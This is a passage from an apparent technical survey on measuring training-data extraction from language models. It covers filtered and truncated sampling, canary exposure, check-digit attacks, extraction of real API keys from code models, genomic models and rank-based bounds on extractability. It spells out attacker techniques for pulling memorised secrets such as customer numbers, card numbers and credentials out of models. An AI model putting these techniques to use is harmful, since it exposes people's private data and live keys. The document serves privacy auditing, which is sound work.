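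Several methods approximate or reach conditioning with less computation than plain discarding. The method of Parys and colleagues starts with ordinary sampling, records each invalid continuation it finds, and subtracts that continuation's probability from later draws. In the two-symbol example, once it has recorded the invalid continuations after 1, it starts with 1 only 9.1% of the time. The samples it keeps follow the conditional distribution exactly at every stage, and it discards fewer samples as the record grows. In some of their tests on generating inputs for software testing, a simpler adaptive method still rejected more than 99% of outputs after 1,000 samples, while theirs rejected between 70% and 95% after 100.

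Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model to estimate the chance of a valid completion. It learns from 1,000 unfiltered outputs for each format, using information that the filtering software already keeps about its place in the format. Averaged over their tests, the method's output was four to five times closer to the conditional distribution than that of ordinary filtering, as measured by KL divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions. The method took at most 1.25 times as long.

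The energy company can estimate Z more simply from the allowed masses. It generates many filtered outputs, multiplies the allowed masses along each one, and averages the products, which gives an unbiased estimate of Z. In the two-symbol example, half the filtered outputs start with 0 and have a product of 1, and the other half are 11 with a product of 0.1, so the average is 0.55. Dividing the unfiltered p_z by Z then gives the secret's probability under conditioning. Lipkin and colleagues use the same masses as weights to correct filtered samples. An attacker who can see token probabilities could do this too. In the example, counting each 11 as a tenth of an output ranks 00 and 01 above it again.

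The company should report the figure that matches the attacker it has specified. If the attacker bans tokens and submits whatever the model generates, that figure is the filtered p_z. If the attacker instead discards invalid outputs, the conditional probability describes the outputs that remain. An attacker who can do either doesn't know which is better for this particular secret, so the company must choose the method in advance rather than use the secret to compute both results and report the higher one.

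### Filtering before or after top-k truncation

Many attackers will use a filter together with top-k or nucleus sampling. Liu and colleagues describe the usual sequence for a model without a filter: apply the temperature, cut the list of tokens, then rescale the remaining probabilities. An attacker can apply the filter before or after the cut, and the order can determine whether extraction is possible.

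Suppose that the prompt is "Your customer number is" and the attacker combines a digits-only filter with top-3 sampling:

| Next token | Unfiltered | Cut to top 3, then filter | Filter, then cut to top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.625 |
| on | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.125 |
| All others | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

If the correct digit is 7, cutting to the top three tokens before filtering makes extraction impossible, because 7 ranks fifth overall. Filtering first moves 7 up to second place, so it survives the cut and has a probability of 0.25. If the correct digit is 4, cutting first is better for the attacker, because 4 is the only digit left. If no digit had been in the top three, cutting first would have left nothing to rescale, and the software would have had to stop or use another rule.

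In the Enron measurements, top-40 sampling ruled out about 9,000 of the 10,000 suffixes for Pythia 2.8B, and Hayes and colleagues report that nucleus sampling with q = 0.9 ruled out only slightly fewer. A filter applied after the cut can't bring any of these suffixes back, because rescaling a probability of zero still gives zero. Applying the filter first can keep a suffix from being ruled out, if the filter bans enough of the tokens that rank above the correct one. For example, if only ten digit tokens are allowed, top-40 sampling never removes a digit.

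Filtering first would not necessarily make most of the 9,000 suffixes extractable. They are ordinary email text, so an attacker would have no such narrow alphabet to filter by, and a token that survives the cut may still have a tiny probability. But for a secret made only of digits, an evaluator who cuts before filtering may report an extraction probability of zero for an attack that would work.

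Temperature can be applied before or after tokens are removed, because it changes each token's weight independently. The evaluator only has to compute the total probability of the allowed tokens at the temperature the attacker will use. On hosted services, the provider decides the order of the sampling steps. OpenAI's logit_bias setting changes the tokens' scores, so tokens banned this way should be removed before a nucleus cut-off is applied.

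### Greedy decoding with a filter

Under greedy decoding, the secret's p_z is either 1 or 0. If it is 0, dividing it by the allowed masses still gives 0, so the evaluator has to apply the filter to the model's original distribution first and then choose the most probable remaining token. The model outputs the secret if, at every position, the filter bans all the tokens that rank above the correct one.

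Banning one token can make extraction certain. In the Pythia 12B example where the correct token ranked second at a single position, banning the top-ranked token there would raise the chance of extracting the secret from 16.2% under top-40 sampling to 100% under greedy decoding. If the banned token appears elsewhere in the suffix, the ban would have to be limited to that position.

The attacker also needs a reason to ban a token that doesn't come from the secret. In another example from Hayes and colleagues, the training text is a Wikipedia article on a Polish village that lies east of the nearby village of Sierakowice. Greedy decoding places it to the south-west, and top-40 sampling returns the true text 9.74% of the time. Someone with a rough map could rule out "south" without having seen the article. The next most probable token might then be "east", or it might be another wrong direction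 that must also be banned.

Results from *PrivacyGuard* suggest how many suffixes such bans could help extract. In its test of Pythia 12B on 10,000 Enron emails, greedy decoding returned 4.5% of the suffixes exactly, while 6.8% had a p_z above 1% under top-40 sampling. So at least 2.3% of the suffixes had more than a 1% chance of being extracted by sampling but were not returned by greedy decoding. For each of these, some set of bans would make greedy decoding return the suffix, but the attacker may not know enough to find that set.

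A digits-only filter may be enough for greedy decoding to extract the customer number. If an opening bracket has a probability of 0.4 at the first position and the correct digit has 0.3, unfiltered greedy decoding will choose the bracket. If the filter bans the bracket and the remaining 0.3 is spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, the correct digit ranks first at every position, and a single greedy query returns the whole number. Random sampling with the same filter takes 64 queries on average. But if a wrong digit outranks the correct one at any position, greedy decoding will never return the number. A sensible attacker would try one filtered greedy query and then switch to sampling, so an evaluator should test that combination.

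### When the assumption behind the filter may be wrong

All these gains depend on the filter permitting the secret. If the customer number contains a letter, or if the model stored it as tokens that the filter bans, the attack can't succeed. An attacker who is unsure has to weigh a higher chance of success if the filter permits the secret against no chance if it doesn't.

Let r be the probability that the assumption is right and G the gain. A single query succeeds with probability r × G × p_z with the filter and p_z without it, so the filter is worth using only if r is greater than 1 / G. For the six-digit number, 1 / G is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, so an attacker who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the number contains only digits would do better using the filter.

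With more queries, the attacker needs to be more certain, because the unfiltered attack will eventually succeed on its own, while an attack with the wrong filter never will. For n queries, the break-even probability is the unfiltered chance of at least one success divided by the filtered chance when the assumption is right:

| Queries | Unfiltered success | Filtered success if the assumption is right | Break-even probability |
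|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| 45 | 3.2% | 50.8% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 7.0% | 79.3% | 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 51.8% | over 99.9% | 51.8% |
| 5,000 | 97.4% | over 99.9% | 97.4% |

An attacker with 1,000 queries who thinks the assumption is equally likely to be right or wrong does better by splitting the queries than by always or never using the filter. If 300 queries use the filter and 700 don't, the attack succeeds 99.5% of the time when the assumption is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong, or about 70% on average. The average is 50% if every query uses the filter and 52% if none do.

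The break-even rule uses the same unfiltered p_z whether or not the assumption holds, but p_z may differ between the two cases. If the model has memorised a number with a hyphen, it will give the hyphen a high probability at that position, leaving little allowed mass for digits. The formula then gives a high gain and a low break-even probability, so the filter looks most attractive when the model's output suggests that the filter is wrong. An attacker who can see token probabilities should lower r after finding an unexpectedly small allowed mass, especially when the prompt is the original text and gives the model no other reason to write something else.

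An evaluator knows the secret and can check whether the filter permits it. If it doesn't, the filtered p_z is zero, but this shows only that one filter failed, so the company should still report the unfiltered p_z. To estimate the risk from an attacker who is unsure of the format, the company can test the filter on many planted numbers, using the same formats in the same proportions as its real records, and count each one the filter excludes as a failure.

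## Restricting output to an assumed alphabet or format

An attacker who bans tokens needs a reason to think that the model can still output the secret without them. A known format provides that reason and also limits the secret to a finite list of candidates. The number of candidates is the product of the numbers of characters permitted at each position, and its base-2 logarithm is the size of the list in bits.

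| Text sought | Candidates | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Six-digit customer number | 10⁶ | 19.9 |
| US Social Security number (nine digits) | 10⁹ | 29.9 |
| Ten-digit number | 10¹⁰ | 33.2 |
| Payment card number (16 digits) | 10¹⁶ | 53.2 |
| Stripe test key (24 letters and digits) | about 10⁴³ | 142.9 |
| Any 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | about 10²³⁵ | 780 |

An attacker who can see token probabilities could score every nine-digit number and guess the most probable ones first. Stripe keys have too many possible values to score this way, so their format is useful mainly for steering what the model generates.

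### Canaries and exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, turned the list of candidates into a measure of memorisation. They place an artificial secret, called a canary, in the training data. The canary has a fixed part, such as "The random number is", and a part drawn at random from a known list. After training, they compute the probability that the model gives to every candidate and sort the candidates from most to least probable. The canary's position is its rank, which is also the number of guesses an attacker would need when working down the list. They then define

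exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

For a ten-digit number, this gives:

| Rank | Exposure in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33.2 |
| 1,000 | 23.3 |
| 5,000,000,000 | 1 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 0 |

A model that has learned nothing about the canary is equally likely to put it anywhere in the list, so the chance of reaching an exposure of e or more by luck is 1 in 2ᵉ. An exposure of 3 for a single canary is therefore weak evidence of memorization, since one in eight would reach it by luck. An exposure of 10 would happen by luck only about once in a thousand.

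In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues trained a small model on financial news with the canary "The random number is 281265017", then scored all one billion possible nine-digit numbers. The canary ranked first, and the runner-up, 281265117, differed by one digit and was about 15 times less probable. However, the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, not 2, so a single greedy query restricted to digits would have missed the canary.

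Exposure therefore applies to an attacker who can score candidates, while the extraction probability p_z applies to one who samples outputs. Exposure also does not show which string a filtered sampler will return most often, because token filtering can reverse the order of the candidates, as it did with the codes 00 and 11. Discarding invalid outputs leaves that order unchanged.

Exposure depends on a canary's rank in the list of possible phrases, not on the size of the gaps between their probabilities. In Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of 10. Carlini and colleagues describe this canary as 1,000 times more likely than a random phrase, but an exposure of 10 means only that it ranked in the top thousandth of the list.

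Evaluators still use exposure. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), an audit of models that predict people's movements, notes its influence on industry audits and on Google's TensorFlow Privacy library. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) compares the probability of the true code with those of other codes because this can reveal slight memorisation even when the model never outputs the code. It also warns that exposure depends on the candidate set. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) calculates an exposure of 19.93 for a canary that ranks first among a million candidates. One that ranks first among ten billion has an exposure of 33.2. An attacker needs one guess for either, so a report should give the rank and the number of candidates as well as the exposure.

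The choice of canary also affects the result. Carlini and colleagues found that a canary's fixed wording made little difference but its random part mattered a great deal. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) reports that an audit's success depends heavily on canary design and proposes generating canaries by sampling from a model at high temperature. For the energy company, the safest canary is a number drawn the same way as its real customer numbers.

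### Estimating a rank without scoring the whole list

Carlini and colleagues estimate that scoring all 10¹⁶ card numbers would take 4,100 years on one graphics processor. An evaluator can instead score a random sample, which is enough to estimate the share of candidates that are at least as probable as the canary. Exposure is the negative base-2 logarithm of that share. If 250 of a million sampled candidates are at least as probable as the canary, the exposure is about 12. If none are, the evaluator learns only that the exposure is probably above 18.

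Carlini and colleagues estimate higher values by fitting a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can be asymmetric, to the candidates' log-probabilities and extrapolating. For the nine-digit canaries, the curve did not differ significantly from the data in a statistical test on a million samples.

The skewed bell curve approximation suits fixed formats but not free text. Hayes and colleagues generated 1,000 continuations for each of five emails from the Enron dataset and found that the curve fitted the results poorly. The shape also varied between emails, so a curve fitted to one would not work for another. Free text lacks the set of comparable alternatives that a random nine-digit number has. An evaluator can use the approximation for planted card numbers after checking the fit, but should compute p_z for ordinary paragraphs.

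An attacker who can quickly find the most probable strings doesn't need a secret's exact rank. Carlini and colleagues adapted Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a network. Their search repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished string and extends it with every character the format allows. It recovered a nine-digit canary after about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. In tests with lists of about 2³⁰ candidates, the search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

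They also tried the search on genuine secrets, using small models each trained on one Enron employee's emails. The search recovered three of ten card and Social Security numbers, with estimated exposures of 52, 48 and 32. The last estimate was for a Social Security number and exceeds the true maximum of 29.9, which can happen because the fitted curve has no upper limit. These results show that the method works on secrets nobody planted, but give little indication of how much a large current model would leak.

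### Tokens, separators and length

An attacker who knows a format in characters still has to translate it into tokens. If tokens can hold one to three digits, a digits-only filter must allow 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 tokens. The model probably learned the number 482915 as the tokens 482 and 915, which a filter that allowed only the ten single digits would ban. The model could still write the number one digit at a time, but the number rarely appeared in that form in training, so the filter might lower p_z.

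There are 24 ways to split any six-digit number into these tokens. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) notes that most software for running models splits text by one standard rule. Teacher forcing on the standard split gives the probability of only one of the 24. The probability that the output contains the right digits is the sum over all of them, so the usual calculation gives a lower bound.

Adding known digits to the prompt can cause a similar problem. If the attacker knows that the number starts with 48 and adds those digits, the model can no longer produce the token 482. It has to continue from a way of splitting the number into tokens that may never have appeared in the training data. An attacker can avoid this by ending the prompt before the number and allowing only first tokens that are consistent with 48.

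The way a secret splits into tokens may also affect how easily a model memorises it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Secret Leakage Risks in Code LLMs* that some of the easiest secrets to memorise look random character by character but much less random token by token. They call this "gibberish bias". Nie and colleagues noticed something similar in generated keys, where tokens in real keys usually held several characters and tokens in fake keys often held one. Two keys of the same length and alphabet can therefore carry different risks, and a single canary may not represent both.

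In another test, Carlini and colleagues planted the number 078-05-1120, which a filter that allows only digits would exclude because of its hyphens. A rule that requires hyphens in the fourth and seventh positions keeps the list at 10⁹ candidates, while one that permits a hyphen anywhere in the eleven characters expands it to 11¹¹, or 38 bits. An attacker who doesn't know whether the training text used hyphens, spaces or no separators would do better to try the three formats separately.

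An attacker who doesn't know whether a number has six, seven or eight digits has 111 million candidates to consider, only 11% more than if it were known to have eight. But candidates of different lengths are difficult to compare, because each further token multiplies a string's probability by at most 1. The string 48291507, for example, can never be more probable than its first six digits, 482915. To rank the candidates fairly, the attacker has to include whatever ends the number, such as a space or the end-of-text token, in each candidate's score.

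An attacker who bans the end-of-text token throughout generation, to stop the model from leaving a key unfinished, loses the model's signal of where the key ends. It is better to ban the token only until the output reaches the shortest possible key length.

### Check digits

Many identifiers include a digit calculated from the others to catch typing errors. Payment cards use the Luhn formula, which doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. The total must be a multiple of ten. Only one final digit satisfies this for any given first fifteen, so there are 10¹⁵ possible 16-digit card numbers instead of 10¹⁶.

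Suppose the energy company's customer numbers followed the same formula. A number that begins 48291 would have to end in 9, because the first five digits contribute 8 + 8 + 4 + 9 + 2 = 31. The list would shrink from a million numbers to 100,000, and the baseline for one guess would rise to 1 in 100,000.

An attacker could use the formula to force the last digit, or could let the model write all six digits and then reject any number that fails the check. In the earlier example, the digits-only filter raises the probability of each correct digit to 0.5. We assume that the nine wrong digits are equally likely and that earlier digits don't affect later ones.

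| Attack | Expected queries for one success | Numbers to try |
|---|---|---|
| Digits only, ignoring the formula | 64 | 64 |
| Forcing the last digit | 32 | 32 |
| Discarding numbers that fail the check | 64 | 6.8 |

Forcing the last digit halves the number of queries, but it turns every wrong five-digit prefix into a valid number that the attacker has to try. When the model generates the last digit, most of its mistakes fail the check, and only about 11% of its outputs pass. An attacker with plenty of queries and three login attempts should therefore discard numbers that fail the check instead of forcing the digit. The advantage would be smaller if the model tended to get later digits wrong after an early mistake.

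Filtering by check digit can also reduce the number of guesses without changing exposure. One of the Enron card numbers had an estimated exposure of 36, which puts it about 145,000th in a list of 10¹⁶. Removing the invalid numbers would leave about 14,500 ahead of it, but its exposure would stay at about 36 because the list would also shrink tenfold. A card that already ranks first has the maximum exposure, which would fall from 53.2 to 49.8, though the attacker would still need one guess.

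### API keys in code models

Nie and colleagues tested a fixed-alphabet filter on real secrets in five open-weight code models with 3 to 15 billion parameters: StableCode, CodeGen2.5, DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama and StarCoder2. They took 1,200 public code files, 200 for each of six types of credential, and cut each file off just after the key's fixed opening characters. They then prompted each model to complete the key, given the truncated line and up to seven lines before it.

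Their method, DESEC, combines the filter with a scoring model that estimates whether each token belongs to a real key. To build the scoring model, they compared real and fake keys generated by StarCoder2. In real keys, token probabilities often started low and rose quickly. By the tenth token, probabilities were above 0.9 in real Google API keys but varied widely in fake keys. The scoring model also uses the gap in probability between a token and the next most probable one, and whether the key is becoming repetitive. DESEC combines this score with the code model's probability for the token.

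DESEC was compared mainly with plain five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial outputs at each step and returns the best complete one. DESEC uses the same kind of search but keeps more partial outputs during the first four steps. It was also compared with HCR, an earlier method that prompts the model to fill in a missing key and decodes greedily.

A generated key counted as plausible if it had the right format and passed checks for randomness, patterns and common words. It counted as real only if the service accepted it or a search of GitHub found it. Each method produced 6,000 outputs in total:

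| Method | Plausible keys | Real keys | Real keys per 100 plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCR | 659 | 230 | 35 |
| Plain beam search | 1,416 | 845 | 60 |
| Scoring model without filter | 860 | 514 | 60 |
| Filter without scoring model | 2,339 | 907 | 39 |
| DESEC (both) | 2,684 | 1,076 | 40 |

Without the scoring model, the filter produced 65% more plausible keys than plain beam search but only 7% more real ones. The gain in real keys came entirely from CodeLlama, where their number rose from 205 to 306. Across the other four models, their total fell from 640 to 601. CodeLlama probably benefited so much because it tends to end keys early.

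The filter looks much more useful when combined with the scoring model, where it doubles the number of real keys from 514 to 1,076, with an increase for every model. But the scoring model without the filter did worse than plain search. Nie and colleagues developed the scoring model from keys generated with the filter on, so it had probably never learned to judge tokens that break the format. The result supports using the two together, but is weak evidence that a filter alone extracts many more secrets.

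Stripe test keys yielded the most real secrets, while Google OAuth client IDs, Slack webhook addresses and Alibaba Cloud key IDs yielded few from any model. Up to 99.5% of the Alibaba outputs were plausible, because a string of 20 letters and digits is easy to produce. As few as 0.5% of the Google client IDs were plausible, because the fixed alphabet did not enforce their opening digits and hyphen. A rule for each position would have made far more of them plausible, but could not have supplied numbers the models hadn't memorised.

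A further test on eight other types, with 100 prompts for each, shows the difference between plausible and real keys most clearly. The totals for the five models are:

| Type of secret | Plausible, plain search | Plausible, DESEC | Real, plain search | Real, DESEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe live secret key | 79 | 181 | 6 | 47 |
| Google OAuth client secret | 43 | 274 | 24 | 23 |
| AWS access key ID | 30 | 39 | 11 | 11 |
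| GitHub personal access token | 9 | 101 | 0 | 0 |
| Flutterwave live and test keys | 171 | 384 | 0 | 0 |
| Midtrans sandbox server key | 43 | 141 | 0 | 0 |
| eBay production client ID | 3 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 378 | 1,139 | 41 | 81 |

DESEC tripled the number of plausible keys and doubled the number of real ones, but Stripe live keys account for the whole increase in real keys. None of DESEC's 101 plausible GitHub tokens was confirmed as real, so an evaluator who counted plausible keys would have reported a large leak of GitHub tokens without a single confirmed case. HCR produced the only confirmed GitHub token in this test.

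The counts of real keys are a lower bound, because a key counted as fake if its owner had revoked it and deleted it from GitHub. Lucky guesses are not a concern with lists as long as 10⁴³ entries. But a key counted as real even if it came from a different file than the prompt, so the counts don't measure p_z for the removed key.

Later work found an even lower share of real keys. In *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained three models on code containing 100 known keys from each of five providers. Because their attacker could see only the models' answers, the researchers trained a local imitation on those answers and ran DESEC on it. Between 1.8% and 10.1% of the plausible keys were real, depending on the provider and the imitation model. Their own method reached 2.4% to 24%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 40% in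 the earlier test, because the imitation may have lost some keys and only planted keys counted as real.

Checking the format of outputs after generation saves an attacker from trying some false keys, but it cannot recover a key that the model didn't generate. When Zhao and colleagues applied HCR's checks to greedy outputs, they never recovered more keys than greedy decoding did without the checks. In a separate test, adding checks for repetitive strings to their own method raised the share of real keys from 6.2% to 6.9%, but every version recovered the same 170 keys.

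### Genomic models and a public alphabet

DNA has an alphabet of four letters, A, C, G and T, which stand for its chemical units, or nucleotides. This alphabet is common knowledge, so anyone attacking a genomic model already knows it. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 in *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*. Evo 2 generates DNA one nucleotide at a time, so it avoids the problems of multi-digit tokens.

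Researchers gave a language model openings of 300 or 500 nucleotides from viruses that infect bacteria and from plasmids, small DNA molecules found mostly in bacteria. For each opening, they collected up to 30 continuations of 5,000 nucleotides, replacing any that were incomplete or contained characters that don't represent nucleotides. They then looked for groups of at least eight continuations that closely matched one another, assuming that a model repeats what it has memorised. They needed no token probabilities or access to the training data to select these groups.

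The attack produced 888 groups, of which 85 (9.57%) contained a match of at least 500 nucleotides with the training data at 99% identity. Related organisms share long stretches of DNA, so a match may come from a relative whose DNA the attacker already has. After removing repetitive sequences and those that matched several records, Mao and colleagues had 22 cases. Eleven remained when they also excluded cases that could be explained by a 99% similar sequence in the attacker's own collection. Lowering that threshold to 98% left four, from two regions of DNA.

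Knowing the alphabet contributed very little to this, because Evo 2 rarely outputs any other characters. In a related test with greedy decoding, 8,049 of 8,100 openings led to a complete, valid continuation within the permitted retries. Even if only half of all attempts had been valid, banning other characters would only have doubled the number of valid continuations per query. Knowing the alphabet also leaves a long list of candidates, since a stretch of 500 nucleotides has 4⁵⁰⁰ possible values, or 1,000 bits.

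The length of the opening mattered more. Across 17 sets of runs, 3% of groups matched the training data with openings of 150 nucleotides, 15% with 300 and 24% with 500. However, there were few matches, and the shortest openings were halves of specially selected longer ones.

Knowing what natural DNA looks like also helped. In the greedy test, Mao and colleagues picked the continuation with the highest average probability from each of 27 runs. None matched the training data, and 26 were repetitive or otherwise too simple. Ranking by probability works for canaries because the alternatives are random strings, none of which is especially probable under the model. In DNA, simple repeats are easy to predict whether or not the model has memorised anything.

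Random canaries avoid the problems caused by both repeats and relatives. Mao and colleagues describe an audit in which Nemecek and colleagues planted random 64-nucleotide sequences in the training data of several genomic models, including the original Evo. There are 2¹²⁸ possible sequences of that length, so no relative would share a canary and no attacker could realistically guess one.

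## Bounding the risk over all decoding settings

Most of the extraction probabilities so far assume one way of sampling, such as top-40 at temperature 1. An attacker may choose another, and no single setting gives the highest extraction probability for every text. Hayes and colleagues found no strict order among the values of k, the nucleus cut-off and the temperature that they tried. An evaluator can recompute p_z for many settings with little extra compute, because they all use the same model scores, but may still miss the setting that best suits a particular secret. Liu and colleagues instead calculate an upper bound that holds for every choice of k and temperature.

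### Risk as a number of queries

The result takes the form of (l, b)-inextractability. A service has this property for a protected set of texts if extracting any run of at least l tokens from the set takes at least 2^b queries on average. The idea comes from cryptography, where a system has b-bit security if the work required for every attack, divided by the attack's chance of success, is at least 2^b.

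On average, one success takes 1 / p_z queries, so

b = −log₂(highest p_z of any protected run)

A lower b means a higher risk:

| b | Expected queries for one success | Queries for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4,714 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 4.8 million |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 19.8 billion |

The most extractable run determines b for the whole set. If a model always repeats the legal disclaimer at the foot of a company's emails, b is 0 for the entire archive, even if every customer number in it is safe. For a large collection, the share of runs that fall below a chosen b is more useful, and Liu and colleagues report this in most of their experiments.

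An attacker who will accept any protected run has a better chance than one who wants a particular run. Liu and colleagues show that with M protected runs, the guarantee weakens by at most log₂ M bits. With b = 32 and a million runs, the guarantee could fall to about 12 bits, or 4,300 queries.

### Why a token of rank r has a probability of at most 1/r

A token's rank is its place when the model's next-token probabilities are sorted from highest to lowest. If the correct token has rank r, its probability is at most 1/r under any combination of top-k sampling and temperature. When k is less than r, top-k sampling removes the token, so its probability is zero. When k is at least r, the r − 1 tokens ranked above it also remain, and each is still at least as probable as the correct token because changing the temperature doesn't change the order. These r probabilities add up to at most 1, so the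 smallest, which belongs to the correct token, is at most 1/r.

Setting k = r and raising the temperature approaches this ceiling. In the earlier example, "Friday" ranked third as a continuation of "The meeting is on". With k = 3, its probability changes as follows:

| Temperature | Monday | Tuesday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
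| 10 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Limit as T grows | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Liu and colleagues correctly say in their main text that the temperature must be high. The proof in their appendix mistakenly lets the temperature go to zero, which is the greedy limit, where the probability of "Friday" vanishes. The bound still holds, because the probability of a token of rank r cannot exceed 1/r at any temperature.

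Multiplying over the l tokens of a suffix gives

p_z ≤ 1 / (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_l)

and n queries succeed at least once with probability at most 1 − (1 − this product)^n. The argument also covers nucleus sampling, which keeps a group of top-ranked tokens just as top-k does.

Their proof shows only that the n-query formula is an upper bound over k and temperature, although their theorem states it as the exact maximum. A service normally applies one k and one temperature to a whole answer, but reaching the bound may require k = 1 at one position and k = 50 at the next. Liu and colleagues examined two training texts in a fine-tuned GPT-2 and found that the best k differed between them, while the best temperature was 1 rather than a high one.

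### One second-ranked token

In the Pythia 12B example from Hayes and colleagues, 49 of the 50 suffix tokens rank first and one ranks second. The bound is therefore 1/2, which corresponds to b = 1 and an average of two queries. Top-40 sampling at temperature 1 returns the suffix only 16.2% of the time.

An attacker could close some of this gap by setting k to 2. All the correct tokens would remain, with fewer alternatives at each position, so the chance would be at least 16.2%. To approach 1/2, the attacker would have to use k = 2 with a high temperature at the 37th token and k = 1 everywhere else. Using k = 2 and a very high temperature throughout would give each correct token a probability of about 1/2, so the chance of getting all 50 right would be about one in a quadrillion.

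The bound can be much looser than this, because it ignores how much less probable the correct token is than the tokens ranked above it. Suppose ten tokens of a suffix each rank second with probability 0.01, and the rest have probability 1. The bound is 1 in 1,024, but the chance of generating the suffix at temperature 1 is 1 in 10²⁰.

The bound also uses the correct token's rank, which the attacker doesn't know, so an evaluator can't compare it with the baseline for guessing. Suppose the ten digits are a model's ten most probable tokens at every position of a six-digit number, but the model ranks them at random. The average of 1/r for one digit is then

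(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) / 10 ≈ 0.293

and for six independent digits it is 0.293⁶, or about 0.00063. This is 630 times the one-in-a-million baseline, although the model has learned nothing about the number. An evaluator who wants evidence of memorisation could calculate the same score for comparable text that the model never saw, which is the kind of comparison that Cooper and colleagues recommend.

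A low ceiling is therefore good evidence that changing k and temperature won't extract a text from a given prompt, while a high one only shows that the evaluator should test real settings.

### Estimating b

The estimation algorithm has four steps:

1. Run each protected text through the model once by teacher forcing, and record the rank and probability of every token.
2. Give a token a score of 1/r if its rank is no greater than m, the number of top token probabilities that the service returns. Otherwise, use the token's unmodified probability as its score.
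3. Multiply the scores within every run of l tokens, starting from each position in turn.
4. Find the highest product in the protected set. Its negative base-2 logarithm is b.

The same pass shows which runs greedy decoding would return, because every token in those runs ranks first. Generating every 50-token run in a 1,000-token text would take 951 × 50 = 47,550 model steps, while computing the ranks takes only one pass.

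The algorithm uses all the preceding text as the prompt for each run. Liu and colleagues tested this choice on 200 extractions from the Enron emails with a fine-tuned GPT-2, and the full preceding text gave the correct suffix the highest average likelihood. A prompt optimised over 72 steps barely outperformed the original 50-token prefix. These results support the choice but don't prove that no better prompt exists. No useful bound could cover every prompt, because a prompt that contains the secret can tell the model to repeat it.

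The second step makes the result depend on m, and when m is small, the result may not be an upper bound. Suppose the correct token ranks 30th with a probability of 0.005. With m = 20, the algorithm scores it at 0.005. But a user who can set k to 30 and raise the temperature can bring its probability close to 1/30, or 0.033. Liu and colleagues call the lower value a practical estimate. They obtain an upper bound by setting m to the vocabulary size.

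The bound depends on what a user can set, but m describes only what a user can see. Suppose a suffix consists of 50 first-ranked tokens, each with a probability of 0.9. If the service returns no probabilities, the algorithm scores the suffix at 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, yet a user who can set the temperature to zero will get it every time. Liu and colleagues list Claude as a service that hides probabilities but lets users control sampling, though Claude 5 Sonnet now ignores temperature, top-k and nucleus settings, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. An evaluator should therefore use the whole vocabulary for m whenever users control the sampling, whether or not they can see probabilities.

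### Extending the bound to banned tokens

The bound covers k and temperature but not token bans, which OpenAI still offers through logit_bias on some models. The following extension is derived from the same argument but does not appear in Liu and colleagues' paper.

A filter removes tokens from the ranking. If the correct token is in the allowed set, its new rank r′ is 1 plus the number of allowed tokens above it. This can be lower than r but never higher. Repeating the earlier argument within the allowed set gives

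filtered p_z ≤ 1 / (r′₁ × r′₂ × … × r′_l)

This holds whether the service filters before or after the top-k cut. If the cut comes first, setting k = r leaves r′ allowed tokens, and a high temperature still brings the correct token's probability close to 1/r′.

Ordinary sampling with a filter can exceed the unfiltered bound. In the earlier example with the prompt "Your customer number is", the digit 7 ranked fifth, so its unfiltered bound is 0.2. Banning everything except digits and then sampling from the top three gave it a probability of 0.25. Among the allowed tokens it ranks second, so the correct bound is 0.5.

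The difference grows over a whole number. Suppose, as before, that the company's model gives each correct digit a probability of 0.3 and divides another 0.3 equally among the nine wrong digits. Suppose also that an opening bracket has the remaining 0.4 at every position. Each correct digit then ranks second overall and first among the digits:

| Attack or bound | Chance of the whole number per query |
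|---|---|
| Unfiltered, T = 1 | 0.07% |
| Unfiltered rank bound, (1/2)⁶ | 1.6% |
| Digits only, T = 1 | 1.6% |
| Digits only, T = 0.5 | 53% |
| Digits only, greedy | 100% |
| Filtered rank bound, 1⁶ | 100% |

The filtered attack just reaches the unfiltered bound at temperature 1 and exceeds it by a factor of 34 at temperature 0.5. If the company had relied on the unfiltered bound, it would have expected an attacker to need at least 64 queries on average, but one greedy query is enough.

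To solve this, the company has to choose the filter based on the attacker's side information before it computes the ranks. It can't take the maximum over all possible filters, because a filter chosen using the answer makes every rank 1 and the ceiling 100%.

Removing logit_bias doesn't always restore the unfiltered bound, because an attacker can still imitate a filter if the service continues partly written answers.

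Beam search can also exceed the bound, even without a filter, because it compares partial texts instead of drawing one token at a time. In the Pythia 12B example, the true suffix was more probable as a whole than the greedy output. A search that kept both as candidates might return the true suffix every time, although the rank bound for that suffix is 1/2. An evaluator should test beam search separately if the attacker has the weights or can reproduce the search through the service.

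### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 Small, which they fine-tuned on Enron emails, and Llama 3.1 8B, which they tested on text from the Pile and on books.

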